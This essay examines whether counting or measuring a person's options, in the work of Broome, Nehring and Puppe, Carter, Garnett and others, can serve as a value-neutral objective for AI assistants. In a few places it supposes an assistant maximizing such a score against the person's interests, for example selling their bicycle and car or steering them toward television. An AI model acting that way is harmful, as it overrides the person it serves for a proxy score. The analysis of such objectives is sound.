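A household robot might have a camera in the living room but no microphone. It can distinguish five outcomes on Evening A, because each channel puts a different picture on the screen, but it cannot detect the volume. On Evening B the person goes out, and the living room looks the same whether they are singing or sawing. Evening A scores 2.32 bits and Evening B scores zero. If the robot gets a microphone that can distinguish all ten volume settings, Evening A rises to 5.64 bits. If it gets access to the person's location instead, Evening B rises to 1 bit. A robot that maximized this score would always arrange the television, even though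 whoever installed the camera had no opinion about whether television is better than singing.

Many systems learn their representations from data, so the training method helps determine which differences count. A model trained to reconstruct camera images has to encode whatever changes a lot of pixels, so the picture on a large television screen affects its representation more than the expression on a friend's face. A model trained to predict how people rate outcomes will encode the differences that the raters care about, which brings the raters' preferences into the measure.

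A quantity that varies smoothly, such as the volume set by a knob, has infinitely many possible values, and Barberà and colleagues note that no simple count works for infinite sets. One alternative is to measure how much space a set takes up, which for the knob is the length of its range. But the result depends on the scale. In decibels, the range from 20 to 40 is twice as long as the range from 50 to 60. Sound power grows tenfold with every 10 decibels, so in units of power the second range is about 90 times longer than the first.

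To stop the splitting, a designer could divide actions by physical units, as the philosopher Ian Carter proposes, or ask which differences between outcomes are worth caring about.

### Broome's principle

John Broome took the second approach in *Weighing Goods* (1991), although his subject was rational choice and not freedom. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) retells his example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But when the choice is between staying at home and mountaineering, Maurice chooses mountaineering. His preferences are circular, which decision theorists normally consider irrational. Maurice replies that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not.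 If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, his preferences are no longer circular.

Broome worried that anyone could defend any preferences in this way. If people may split outcomes as finely as they like, no pattern of choices is inconsistent. The cardinality ranking has the same weakness, since with enough splitting it can support almost any verdict. Broome therefore proposed a principle of individuation. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) quotes a version in which an observer should count two outcomes separately if some difference "makes it rational to have a preference between them", and should otherwise treat them as one.

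Under this principle, a comfortable volume and a painful one on Evening A count as two options, while volumes 6 and 7 count as one unless there is some reason to prefer one of them. This count is sensible, but it depends on which preferences are rational. Anyone who uses it to measure a person's options therefore has to take a view about what is worth preferring, which was supposed to be unnecessary under premise (2).

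Broome also considered another remedy, which lets Maurice treat his two ways of staying at home as distinct outcomes but requires him to be indifferent between them. Either remedy would stop Maurice from explaining away his circular preferences. But the two remedies lead to different counts of outcomes, because under this one he still has two ways of staying at home even though he must be indifferent between them.

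Baccelli and Mongin find the word "rational" ambiguous. It may mean only that a preference is consistent with the person's other preferences. The principle then prevents very little splitting, since someone with a lucky number can consistently prefer volume 7. "Rational" may instead mean that the preference is justified, and then anyone who applies the principle needs a theory of which things are worth wanting.

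They also discuss a rule that treats two outcomes as distinct only if the person prefers one of them, which they would choose if they had to pick a principle. But an assistant cannot apply this rule without finding out what the person wants, and an option-counting objective is designed to avoid that. Mamou argues that decision theory assumes, without offering a way to check, that the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the person. An assistant that counts options makes the same assumption.

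Fine splitting is also a problem for premise (1). In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This makes sense, because the offer reveals something about the host. To describe the choices as consistent, a theorist can say that tea with a host who also offers cocaine is a different outcome from tea with a host who doesn't. But Baccelli and Mongin point out that, after this redescription, we can no longer compare the option sets by whether one contains the other. The guarantee behind premise (1) depends on that comparison, so it fails whenever a new option changes what the old ones are.

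### The same outcomes divided three ways

Suppose a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist all start from the full list, with 50 combinations of channel and volume on Evening A and 64 places to sit or work on Evening B. Each of them applies Broome's principle, merging outcomes whose differences give no reason for a preference on their own theory. They agree about the facts:

- The five channels are showing comedies that the person would find equally funny, and the person's niece produced the one on channel 4.
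- Volumes 1 and 2 are inaudible, and volumes 9 and 10 are painful. From volume 6 upward the sound disturbs a neighbour, who never complains.
- The person would find the choir slightly more pleasant than the workshop, wherever they sat or worked.
- A master carpenter teaches whoever takes the bench by the window.

The hedonist counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in how pleasant they are. The five comedies therefore count as one, which leaves three outcomes on Evening A: silence, a comfortable volume and a painful volume. Evening B has two, the choir and the workshop.

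The desire theorist has to know what the person wants. This person wants to hear the programme without pain, to leave the neighbour in peace and to give the niece one more viewer, though satisfying the last two wishes would not change how the evening feels. The volume settings fall into four groups (1–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–10) and the channels into two, so Evening A has eight outcomes. The person wants to sing and wants to make something, but has no wishes about chairs or benches, so Evening B has two outcomes. A theorist who counts informed desires might add a third outcome if the person would want the carpenter's lessons after learning what they involve.

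The objective-list theorist's list includes friendship, knowledge and skill, but not pleasure. None of the 50 combinations on Evening A offers any of the listed goods, so they all count as one outcome. Evening B has three outcomes: company at the choir, practice at an ordinary bench, and proper instruction at the bench by the window.

| Division | Evening A | Evening B |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 50 outcomes, 5.64 bits | 64 outcomes, 6 bits |
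| Hedonist | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 2 outcomes, 1 bit |
| Desire theorist | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | 2 outcomes, 1 bit |
| Objective-list theorist | 1 outcome, 0 bits | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits |

The formula is the same in every row and refers to no theory of well-being, so it is neutral in content. But it ranks Evening A higher when the hedonist or the desire theorist divides the outcomes, and Evening B higher when the objective-list theorist does.

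None of the three would want an assistant to maximize these numbers as they stand. Two of the hedonist's three outcomes on Evening A are silence and pain, and some economists would leave such options out because no reasonable person would choose them. The hedonist's division also gives odd results when outcomes are equally good. If the workshop became exactly as pleasant as the choir, the two would count as one outcome and Evening B would score zero, although the person could still do two very different things. The hedonist could follow Basteck and Lojkine and separate outcomes whenever a possible change of taste would make one more pleasant than the other, but that would probably separate the five comedies too.

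A developer who didn't want to choose between the theories could combine their divisions in two even-handed ways, which give opposite results. If two outcomes count as different whenever any theory separates them, Evening A has eight outcomes and Evening B has three, so the assistant arranges the television. If they count as different only when every theory separates them, Evening A has one outcome and Evening B has two, so the person chooses between the choir and the workshop.

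## Measuring how different the options are

Counting options requires deciding whether each pair of outcomes is one option or two. Economists who study diversity allow for degrees of difference, so a distinct option that resembles one already in the set adds less than an option of a new kind would.

In an example from the philosopher Lawrence Crocker, two people each have two possible careers. The one who could become a baseball pitcher or a poet seems to have a wider choice than the one who could become a pitcher or a shortstop, which is another position on a baseball team. Cote cites a similar example from Norman Daniels, in which a shopper choosing among 21 brands of detergent hardly seems freer than one choosing among seven.

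Variety matters partly because it insures against not knowing what will suit someone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a career in baseball would suit a person and, independently, a 50% chance that poetry would. The person has a 50% chance of finding a career that suits them if only the two baseball careers are open, but a 75% chance if pitching and poetry are. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist could all accept this reasoning, even though each has a different idea of what makes a career suit someone. So variety looks like a better aim than the number of options for an assistant meant to stay neutral.

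Not everyone judges freedom this way. In the hospital survey by Ferreira and colleagues, almost as many participants thought that adding a near-duplicate hospital increased freedom as thought that adding a clearly different one did. But all the hospitals offered the same operation, so even the clearly different one differed from the others much less than a poet differs from a pitcher.

### Ranges, groups and rankings of pairs

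One way to measure variety is to treat options as points in a space and measure how far they spread. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert 1993) ranks option sets by their range. On a line, this is the stretch between the two outermost points. In more dimensions, it is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. *On Measuring Freedom* (Rosenbaum 2000) also starts from the range of actions open to a person, and measures it by the distance between the two options that are furthest apart.

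Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, objects that both rankings give no weight to options between the extremes. If political opinions lie on a left-right scale, a country that permits only the two extremes has as much freedom of speech, on these rankings, as one that also permits the positions in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this result, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on the extreme opinions. But the rankings also imply that a country that bans only the extreme right has less freedom of speech than one that bans everything except the extremes. Rosenbaum concedes that the number of options may have to count as well.

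Pattanaik and Xu (2000) instead start from a list of which options are similar. They sort the options in a set into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to each other, and score the set by the number of groups. The five channels on Evening A form one group, while the choir and the workshop on Evening B form two, so Evening B ranks higher.

This ranking handles near-duplicates but ignores degrees of difference. Van Hees compares a blue train with a red bus and with a glass of red wine. The bus is more like the train than the wine is. But if both count as dissimilar to the train, then on this ranking a choice between the train and the bus offers as much freedom as a choice between the train and the wine.

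Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, rank pairs of options by how dissimilar they are, without putting numbers on the differences. They think most biologists would agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but not that it differs exactly twice as much. Their method then ranks each set of options by its most dissimilar pair. In their example, walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel between two cities, so someone who can only walk or take the train has as diverse a set as someone who can also cycle and drive. An assistant that maximized this kind of diversity could sell the person's bicycle and car without reducing it. Bervoets and Gravel acknowledge that the result is counterintuitive and suggest breaking ties by the next most dissimilar pair, which would prevent the sale.

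Even with the tie-break, a set with one very dissimilar pair of options ranks above a set with any number of moderately dissimilar options. An observer who wants to weigh the number of differences against their size has to know how large each difference is.

### Trouble with distances

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 1992 that each new option should add to a set's score its distance from the nearest option already in the set. Under this rule, the same set can get different scores depending on the order in which its options are added. Van Hees mentions holidays in Greece that differ only in length. Suppose the distance between two holidays is the difference in weeks, and a single holiday scores zero. If we start with one week, then add two weeks and then three, each addition is worth 1, for a total of 2. If we add three weeks before two, the additions are worth 2 and 1, for a total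 of 3.

The order matters unless, among any three options, the two largest distances are equal. Evolutionary trees have this property, because two closely related species are equally far from a third that branched off earlier. The holidays don't, since their distances are 1, 1 and 2. Weitzman also gave a more general formula, but Nehring and Puppe object in *Diversity* that, under this formula, an option can add more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it.

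Dropping Weitzman's arithmetic and asking only for a ranking can also fail. Van Hees considers a rule that sounds like common sense. When either of two options could be added to a set, the one further from the set adds more freedom, and if they are equally far from it, they add the same. No transitive ranking can follow this rule if an option's distance from a set is its distance from the nearest member. Four options, holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, are enough to prove this.

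1. Start with {1, 4}. Two weeks and three weeks are each one week from the nearest member, so {1, 2, 4} ~ {1, 3, 4}.
2. Start with {3, 4}. One week is further from the set than two weeks is, so {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
3. By transitivity, {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
4. Start with {2, 4}. One week and three weeks are each one week from the nearest member, so {1, 2, 4} ~ {2, 3, 4}, which contradicts step 3.

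Measuring a new option's distance from a set by the furthest member, or by a mixture of the nearest and the furthest, leads to contradictions with closely related rules. Adding up the distances to all the members produces a consistent but strange ranking. Suppose someone can take a holiday of 7 or 21 days. A 14-day holiday is 7 days from each, for a total of 14. A 6-day holiday is 1 day from the first and 15 from the second, for a total of 16, so it adds more freedom although it is almost the same as the 7-day holiday. Requiring, as van Hees does, that a near-duplicate never add more than a clearly different option leads to contradictions again.

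Du and colleagues use the variance of the places a person might end up as a fast substitute for empowerment, and it has the same fault. The numbers 6, 7 and 21 have a variance of about 47, while 7, 14 and 21 have a variance of about 33. A robot that relied on variance would choose the first set, even though 6 and 7 are nearly the same.

Van Hees's contradictions concern particular ways of combining distances, but Nehring and Puppe show that pairwise distances can leave out something that matters to diversity no matter how they are combined. Their example uses strings of zeros and ones, which can stand for the features of five activities.

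| Activity | In company | Outdoors | Uses the hands | Musical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at home | no | no | no | no |
| Practising the guitar | no | no | yes | yes |
| Carpentry workshop | yes | no | yes | no |
| Digging the garden | no | yes | yes | no |
| Choir rehearsal | yes | no | no | yes |

Suppose a person can read, practise the guitar or go to the workshop, and an assistant can add either the garden or the choir. In both of the resulting sets, every activity differs from every other in exactly two features, so any formula based only on pairwise distances gives the two sets the same score. But adding the garden lets the person choose, for each feature, between an activity that has it and one that doesn't, while adding the choir still leaves them with no outdoor activity.

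Pairwise distances are enough to measure how different a set of options is only when the options' features have a simple structure, such as biological categories nested inside larger ones. They can fall short when features link options in a ring. For example, the guitar and the choir share music, the choir and the workshop share company, and the workshop and the guitar share work with the hands, but none of these features belongs to all three. Everyday activities probably form many such rings.

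### Counting each attribute once

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from the attributes instead of the distances. Each attribute has a weight, and a set's diversity is the total weight of all the attributes that at least one member has:

v(S) = Σ λ(a), summed over every attribute a that some option in S has

Here λ(a) ≥ 0 is the weight of attribute a. Each attribute's weight counts only once, however many members share it. A whale and a rhinoceros are both mammals, so their combined score is the sum of their separate scores minus the weight of "mammal". If a whale and a shark share no attribute on the list, their scores add up.

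Suppose watching television, singing with others and making things each have a weight of 4 on the two evenings. Each option also has a weight of 0.1 for whatever is unique to that channel or activity.

- Evening A: 4 for television, plus 5 × 0.1 for the channels, makes 4.5.
- Evening B: 4 for singing and 4 for making things, plus 2 × 0.1, makes 8.2.

Another television channel would add 0.1 to Evening A, while the choir would add 4.1. The formula also measures the distance between two options, which is the weight of the attributes that one has and the other lacks. Two channels are 0.1 apart, and the choir and the workshop are 4.1 apart. The objection to Weitzman's formula doesn't apply here, because an option can never add more to a set than it would add to a smaller set inside it.

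Counting options is the special case in which the shared attributes have no weight and every option's identity has the same weight. Evening A then scores 0.5 to Evening B's 0.2. Even the small weight for identity can matter if someone splits the options finely enough. If ten volume settings for each channel count as separate options, Evening A scores 4 + 50 × 0.1 = 9, more than Evening B.

Suppose the channels show a comedy, a thriller, a documentary, a football match and a concert. A designer who thinks these differ as much as singing and carpentry do might replace the single television attribute with five genre attributes, each with a weight of 4. Evening A then scores 5 × 4 + 0.5, or 20.5, and beats Evening B's 8.2. A more cautious designer could keep the television attribute at 4 and add a smaller weight for each genre. Evening A would still win if each genre's weight were above 0.74,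 which is less than a fifth of singing's weight.

### Who sets the weights

The formula is neutral in content, but it produces no score until someone supplies a list of attributes and their weights. Nehring and Puppe sum over the attributes "deemed relevant in the specific context". Seven options have 127 possible attributes, one for every group of options that might have something in common, so anyone using the formula has to be selective.

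Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, applies the model to freedom and describes two ways to obtain the weights, which use the same formula but require different information. One is a direct value judgment about how much the ability to bring about an attribute matters to a person's freedom. The other is to find out what a person, or a population, is likely to want. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that only singing will satisfy the person tonight, and that they would then gain 20 units from being able to sing. Singing gets a weight of 4 (one-fifth of 20), and the score of the whole set is the person's expected gain.

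The two methods give different results for options that a person will never take. In Sher's example, Ann is so loyal to the government that she would never criticize it. If the weights depend on what she will want, her freedom to criticize it gets no weight, though many people would still object if the government took that freedom away. Sher combines the two scores in a weighted average, which requires a further judgment about how much each should count.

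A hedonist would list kinds of pleasant experience, such as rest, laughter and exhilaration, and weight each by how likely the person is to enjoy it and how much. If the person is exhausted, rest might weigh 8, while the pleasures of singing and of carpentry weigh 2 each. Evening A would then score higher, 8 to 4. The hedonist would weight the five genres separately only if they felt different to watch.

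A desire theorist would look at what the person wants. Someone who follows football and loves thrillers may want different things from those two channels, so splitting television into genres makes sense for this person. But if the weights reflect the person's whole life rather than just tonight, a wish to make things could outweigh all five channels.

An objective-list theorist whose list includes friendship, knowledge and skill would give weight to two parts of Evening B, the company at the choir and the training at the workshop. On Evening A, only the documentary might count. If it does, and each good has a weight of 4, Evening B scores 8 and Evening A scores 4. The hedonist scored Evening A at 8 and Evening B at 4.

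### Is similarity relative to interests?

Perhaps the weights seem to favour one theory of well-being only because they combine how different two options are with how good they are. A designer could try to set the weights from similarity alone, just as a biologist can compare species without preferring one.

Any two options are alike in some ways and different in others. If all 127 possible attributes of the seven options had equal weight, two television channels would be as different from each other as a channel and the choir, because each option has exactly 32 attributes that any other option lacks. The channels are obviously more alike, but to get that result someone has to give some attributes more weight than others, and it is hard to explain that choice without mentioning what people care about.

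Biologists face the same problem. Whether a whale is more like a rhinoceros or a shark depends on whether the relevant attribute is being a mammal or living in the ocean. In *Why the measurement of species diversity requires prior value judgements*, Baumgärtner argues that measuring species diversity requires making value judgments first. Ian Carter hopes instead to capture variety through the physical extent of actions, without any weights.

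Van Hees holds that preferences bear on the value of freedom but are not needed to say what freedom is. He and Rosenbaum could reply that judgments of similarity rest on interests that nearly everyone shares. Most people need to get to work and care how long it takes, so even those who disagree about the best way to travel can agree that a train differs more from a car than a red car does from a blue one. Judgments of similarity would then involve values but be less partisan than judgments of worth.

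Cote suggests measuring how dissimilar two options are by how likely any given person is to have a preference between them, or by how strong a preference we should expect. Neither measure depends on which option people prefer or on whether either option is good. For example, if half the population loves opera and hates boxing, and the other half has the opposite tastes, opera and boxing are very dissimilar even though people disagree about which is better.

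This reply works well for pitchers and poets, because all three theories would probably agree that the two baseball careers are more alike. It works less well where the theories classify options differently. Suppose a person can have a video call with an old friend, and an assistant can add one other option, either a call with a program that imitates the friend so well that the person would never notice, or an hour of television comedy.

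Suppose 95 people in 100 would have a preference between the friend and the imitation, and 80 in 100 would have one between the friend and the comedy. On Cote's first measure, the imitation adds more variety than the comedy. A hedonist has to disagree, because the two calls feel exactly the same, while the comedy offers a different experience. An objective-list theorist who cares only about friendship sees no difference between the additions, since neither provides friendship. A desire theorist can accept the result if this person is one of the 95, but not if the person only wants to hear a familiar voice.

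The measure doesn't imply that the friend is better than the imitation, so Cote is right that it doesn't measure worth. But it implies that the difference between them matters, which a hedonist denies. Most people care about the difference, but that won't persuade the hedonist, who thinks people can want things that don't affect how well their lives go.

Relying on shared interests also brings preferences back in, though the assistant can now ask about a whole population's preferences instead of just those of the person it is helping. The population's answer may be wrong for an unusual person. Few viewers would care which of two equally funny comedies they watched, so the measure would count the two as near-duplicates, even for someone whose niece produced one of them. Most people may also lack experience with the options. If they have never tried singing in a choir or working with wood,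 they may have no preference between the two, and Evening B would seem to offer hardly any variety.

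## Measuring overall freedom without value judgments

Measures of variety need weights, and so far the weights have come from what people care about. In *A measure of freedom*, the philosopher Ian Carter (1999) tries to do without them. He bases a person's overall freedom on the space and time that all their possible actions would occupy. If this works, premise (2) is safe, because an observer could measure the extent of a person's options in metres and seconds.

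### Valuing freedom as such

Carter thinks freedom has both specific and non-specific value. Its specific value is the value of being free to do some particular thing, such as practise a religion. Cote compares its non-specific value to the value of money. People have reason to want more money before they know what they will spend it on, even though money is only a means to other things.

Carter has several arguments for this. A released prisoner is overjoyed simply at being free, with nothing particular in mind to do. People also cannot foresee how their aims will change, so some freedom in reserve is useful. Liberals want the state to stay neutral between citizens' ideas of a good life, so they are badly placed to judge which freedoms are worth having. Autonomy also seems to need freedom in general rather than any particular freedom, because someone can take a risk, stick to a principle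 or admit a mistake in pursuit of almost any aim.

These arguments will persuade some theorists of well-being more than others. A hedonist can count the prisoner's joy, but only for as long as it lasts. The argument from autonomy will persuade an objective-list theorist who has autonomy on the list. All three kinds of theorist can accept the argument from changing aims, which treats freedom as a means. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, calls it fairly uncontroversial that more freedom of choice tends to help people get better outcomes, but controversial that it has value of its own. But this is only a tendency, and an assistant that maximizes the amount of freedom may end up in cases where more freedom doesn't improve outcomes.

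Some liberals reject non-specific value. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka think that people should care about particular freedoms, such as freedom of speech and conscience, and that talk of overall freedom adds nothing. If the freedom to worship is important, that is already a reason to protect it, without the further claim that protecting it makes people freer overall.

In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021), Carter agrees that overall freedom is redundant if its measure depends on how valuable each option is, because it then measures only how well a person's freedom serves other values. But he concludes that such measures are the wrong ones. If freedom is valuable as such, it matters how much of it a person has, and that amount cannot depend on the worth of what the person is free to do.

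Likewise, if an assistant's developer weights each option by how good it would be for the person, the assistant is promoting whatever the developer thinks is good, and the developer might as well state that as the objective. An objective that counts options has a distinct purpose only if the amount of freedom matters in itself or is a good guide to something else that matters.

### Actions as events in space and time

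Carter starts from Hillel Steiner's measure, the proportion of actions that other people leave a person free to take. Carter then tries to fix the size of an action so that nobody can change the result by counting one action as several.

1. Identify each action with a bodily movement. A driver who stretches an arm out of the window and thereby signals a turn has made one movement, which an observer can describe in several ways. New descriptions do not create new actions.
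2. Divide space and time into small cells of a fixed size. A hand could follow infinitely many paths through the air, but only finitely many through this grid.
3. Weight each movement by the space and time that it and its foreseeable effects would occupy. If one person's clap would start an avalanche and another's would not, the first person's clap counts for more.
4. Count overlapping effects once. Someone could fire a gun with either hand and send the bullet along the same path, so the path should not count twice.
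5. Consider which actions the person could perform in combination, at the same time or in sequence.
6. Divide the total for the combinations that are open by the total for all the combinations that would be open if nobody prevented anything.

The fifth step matters because a threat or a law can leave each action possible on its own but rule out some combinations. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves the victim able to keep either one, but not both. Or suppose someone could join an illegal march tonight and sing in the choir tomorrow, but the police hold every marcher for a day. The person can still march or sing, but the police have ruled out one of the four combinations (both, only the march, only the choir, neither). If all four count equally, the person's freedom falls from 1 to ¾. Carter also allows for probability, so if the police catch only half the marchers, the expected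 figure is ⅞.

The choice of a proportion is less well supported than the steps leading up to it. Steiner defends it on the grounds that people are freer when they can do more and less free when others prevent more, but Cote points out that many formulas satisfy both conditions. Suppose one person can take ten actions and other people prevent none, while a second person can take 1,000 and other people prevent ten. Steiner's formula gives the first person 1 and the second 0.99, so it ranks the first person as freer. The philosopher Matthew Kramer squares the top of the fraction, which gives scores of 10 and about 990 and reverses the order. Measuring space or time cannot settle which formula is right.

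Nobody could carry out these measurements on a real person, so Carter suggests indicators that are easier to observe, such as the market value of a person's possessions and skills. This makes some sense because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on liberty explains, other people will stop anyone who tries to leave a shop with a jacket they cannot pay for. But this indicator, like the count of goods for sale within a mile of home, would miss most of what neighbours do together without payment.

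### Washing powder and wine

Carter also hopes that physical extent will track variety without having to decide which differences matter. His test case is Norman Daniels's shopper, who chooses among 21 brands of detergent. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, quotes Carter's explanation of why the extra brands add so little freedom. The first brand lets the shopper wash clothes, and a second that works equally well adds only the action of taking a different packet off the shelf.

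Suppose, using made-up numbers, that washing the clothes occupies 100 units of space and time and taking a packet off the shelf occupies one. The shopper then has 107 units with seven brands and 121 with 21 brands. Tripling the number of brands increases the total by only 13%, which is about what most people would expect.

Kramer noticed that the argument conflicts with another part of Carter's theory. If the measure adds up combinations of actions, buying Persil and washing clothes is one combination, buying Daz and washing clothes is another, and the washing counts in both. Seven brands give 7 × 101 = 707 units and 21 brands give 2,121, so the freedom triples after all. Carter kept the argument about washing powder and said he would rather find fault with his formula.

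Garnett doubts that a better formula would be enough. In Garnett's example, one restaurant offers you fifty wines of different varieties at lunch, and another offers you fifty wines at dinner that are all merlot. The bottles have the same size, price and alcohol content, and anything you could do after drinking a Chianti you could also do after drinking a merlot. To rule out any difference in later actions, Garnett suggests imagining that the diners are prisoners choosing a last drink before their execution. The lunch list is plainly more varied, but the two lists are nearly identical in physical extent. Carter cannot reply that only the Chianti lets you savour a Chianti's bouquet, because on his own theory savouring the bouquet is another description of drinking the wine.

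Options can also cover a large physical extent but offer little variety. Cote describes Italian cities where every affordable restaurant seems to be a pizzeria. If the pizzerias are far apart, eating at one hardly overlaps physically with eating at another, whereas a Thai restaurant and a Korean one may be next door to each other. Ronen Shnayderman, another philosopher, traces the problem to the theory itself and not just the formula. On this view, options are diverse when they differ significantly, and whether a difference is significant depends on values that Carter's measure deliberately leaves out.

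Evening B would probably score higher on Carter's measure. The channels on Evening A differ by the movement of a thumb and the light from a screen, while the choir and the workshop are in different buildings, and the workshop involves moving timber. An objective-list theorist would welcome this result. But suppose the rehearsal and the carpentry lesson take place by video call. The person would sit in front of the same screen as for the television, and most of Evening B's advantage would vanish, although much of the company and teaching would remain. Cote makes a similar point about computers, on which someone can watch a film, mark essays or play chess without leaving the chair. Many of the options a software assistant provides are like this.

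Carter could give up the claim about variety and say that he is measuring only the amount of freedom. In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, Carter (2004) argues that freedom and freedom of choice differ, and that separating them may help to settle disputes about similar options. One could then say that the two wine lists give you equal freedom but that the lunch list gives you more of a choice. This is coherent, but it makes the amount of freedom a less attractive target for an assistant, because most people who want options want the lunch list.

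### Traffic lights in Albania

Charles Taylor objected in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979) that counting gets even easy comparisons wrong. Communist Albania had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. In Britain people could worship as they liked, but drivers in London had to stop at red lights many times a day. If we count the actions each country restricted, Albania may come out freer, since people drive across town far more often than they go to church. Taylor thought such a count misses that freedom matters because people have purposes, some of which are more important to them than others.

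The same example appears in *Blogging at Libertarianism.Org, Part 3* (2013), a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post that draws a broader conclusion. The post argues that any purely quantitative comparison of societies' freedom is arbitrary, and that the goal of maximizing freedom is therefore incoherent.

Carter's measure handles the example better than a simple count. A red light delays a driver for a minute and leaves almost every combination of actions open. A state that enforces a ban on worship with prison closes every combination of worship with the things that prison would prevent, which may include years of work, travel and family life. Britain could therefore be much freer on this measure. But the result depends on the prison sentence, not on the religion. A ban on whistling that carried the same sentence would reduce freedom by a similar amount, though Taylor would surely think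 the ban on worship far worse.

Kramer combines the two approaches. According to Carter, Kramer starts from physical extent and multiplies it by a factor that reflects how much each freedom is worth. Suppose that, over some period, driving across town without stopping occupies 1,000 units of space and time and worship occupies ten. Worship then contributes more to freedom if its multiplier is more than 100 times the multiplier for driving. Kramer admits that people sometimes misjudge which freedoms are important but thinks they are very often right, and it is not difficult to judge that worship matters more than driving without red lights.

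Kramer lets the multipliers depend only on values that freedom serves in general, regardless of what a person is free to do, so that they don't just reflect what an observer values. Carter told Costella that he had never understood why this restriction helps, since the multiplier for worship still depends on the value of being free to worship in particular. The restriction also doesn't make the multipliers neutral among theories of well-being. If autonomy is one of the permitted values, a hedonist will object that it should affect the score only through the pleasure it brings. If the multipliers depend on pleasure, an objective-list theorist can object that worship counts for no more than an equally enjoyable drive.

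### Why measure in metres?

Carter's measure contains no multipliers, but somebody still had to choose to measure space and time. The economist Robert Sugden bases an objection on this choice in *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003). He shares John Stuart Mill's belief that people need room to develop in ways that nobody has foreseen. To measure that room, an observer has to divide up the options somehow. Unless the division is arbitrary, it will rest on assumptions about what people normally or reasonably want, and original people want something else. Measures of opportunity are therefore always "biased against individuality and originality", in words that Garnett quotes.

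Sugden accepts that Carter has a coherent measure of change, but it measures change from a physicist's perspective, in which things change to the extent that objects move. A biologist or an artist would notice different changes. Suppose one painter can use a hundred shades of blue on a small canvas, and another can use a single shade on canvases of a hundred sizes. The second painter can probably move more paint and canvas around, but that doesn't show that this painter has more room to develop as an artist. Sugden argues that no measure of that room would be neutral.

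Carter replies by separating three properties that a concept can have:

- A value-free concept has no ethical terms in its definition.
- A value-neutral concept does not imply that any one of a given set of ethical positions is better than the others. This comes in degrees, because the set can be larger or smaller.
- A value-independent concept is one whose definition people can justify without appealing to ethical considerations at all.

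Radoilska, in *Distinguishing Value-Neutrality from Value-Independence*, credits Kramer with introducing the distinction between value-neutrality and value-independence. Carter thinks Sugden has shown, at most, that no measure of freedom is value-independent. Carter can accept that conclusion because he is willing to give ethical reasons for measuring the physical side of action. He insists only that the resulting measure be value-free, and says it need not even be very value-neutral.

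Garnett thinks this reply misreads the objection. Sugden has ethical reasons of his own for valuing opportunity, so he is unlikely to demand a measure that needs no ethical reasons. He argues that these reasons call for a measure that is neutral between all conceivable ways of life, including those nobody has thought of yet, and that no measure can be that neutral.

Even so, Garnett sides with Carter. When people value room for individuality, they value something reasonably definite, and their reasons for valuing it can help them choose between rival measures. Physical extent may or may not be the best measure, but arguing about which measure to use assumes that measurement is possible.

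This answers the charge of impossibility well, but it answers the charge of bias less well, since the best available measure may still give the painter with a hundred blues a low score. It also relies on people valuing opportunity for the same reasons. Sugden and Carter can appeal to common ground because they both draw on Mill. But a hedonist who values opportunities for the pleasure they lead to and an objective-list theorist who values them for the friendships they lead to may have no reason to choose the same measure.

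### Garnett's three parts

Garnett's own proposal starts from the state. He assumes that a state should be neutral, to some extent, in disputes between its citizens about what is valuable, and he collects five reasons for this:

- Fallibility: the state's judgments about value may be mistaken.
- Knowledge: even true beliefs about value do not amount to knowledge unless people can challenge them.
- Progress: everyone can learn from other people's experiments in living.
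- Autonomy: acting on one's own values is an essential part of a flourishing life.
- Reciprocity: it is wrong to force people to do things for reasons that they can reasonably reject.

These reasons favour a wide range of options over a large number of them. Fallibility favours variety because it protects better against mistakes, as with the careers in baseball and poetry. Garnett also imagines a state that recognizes only heterosexual marriages but lets couples choose among many fonts and layouts for the licence. Its citizens have many marriage options but very little room to live differently. Number alone can seem almost worthless, as when someone can choose one of 500 identical cans of Coke instead of one of 50.

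But judgments of variety depend on interests. If we sorted careers by their first letter instead of by what people do in them, the poet and the pitcher would belong together. Garnett is therefore left with three claims that are each plausible but hard to hold together:

1. The reasons for neutrality are reasons to give freedom non-specific value.
2. The non-specific value of an option set depends on its variety.
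3. Judgments of variety depend on values.

The purpose of non-specific value was to avoid taking sides about values, and the second and third claims bring values back in.

One solution is a weaker neutrality, under which the state avoids judging which options are best but may still judge which are alike. Garnett has some sympathy with this. If a dictator who permits only the activities he approves of later permits a wide range of others, his subjects are almost certainly much better placed to live as they choose, even though the range is wide only by his own classification. Even opponents in the abortion debate can agree that two packets of contraceptives offer a narrower choice than a contraceptive and an abortion, without agreeing on which choice is more valuable.

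Someone who insists on strict neutrality could instead drop the second claim and measure only quantity. Garnett prefers a compromise in which non-specific value depends on both variety and quantity. A full assessment of a person's freedom then covers the specific value of the options, their variety and their quantity. Garnett gives no formula for combining the three, but denies that the weights are arbitrary. The weights depend on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, which philosophers can argue about.

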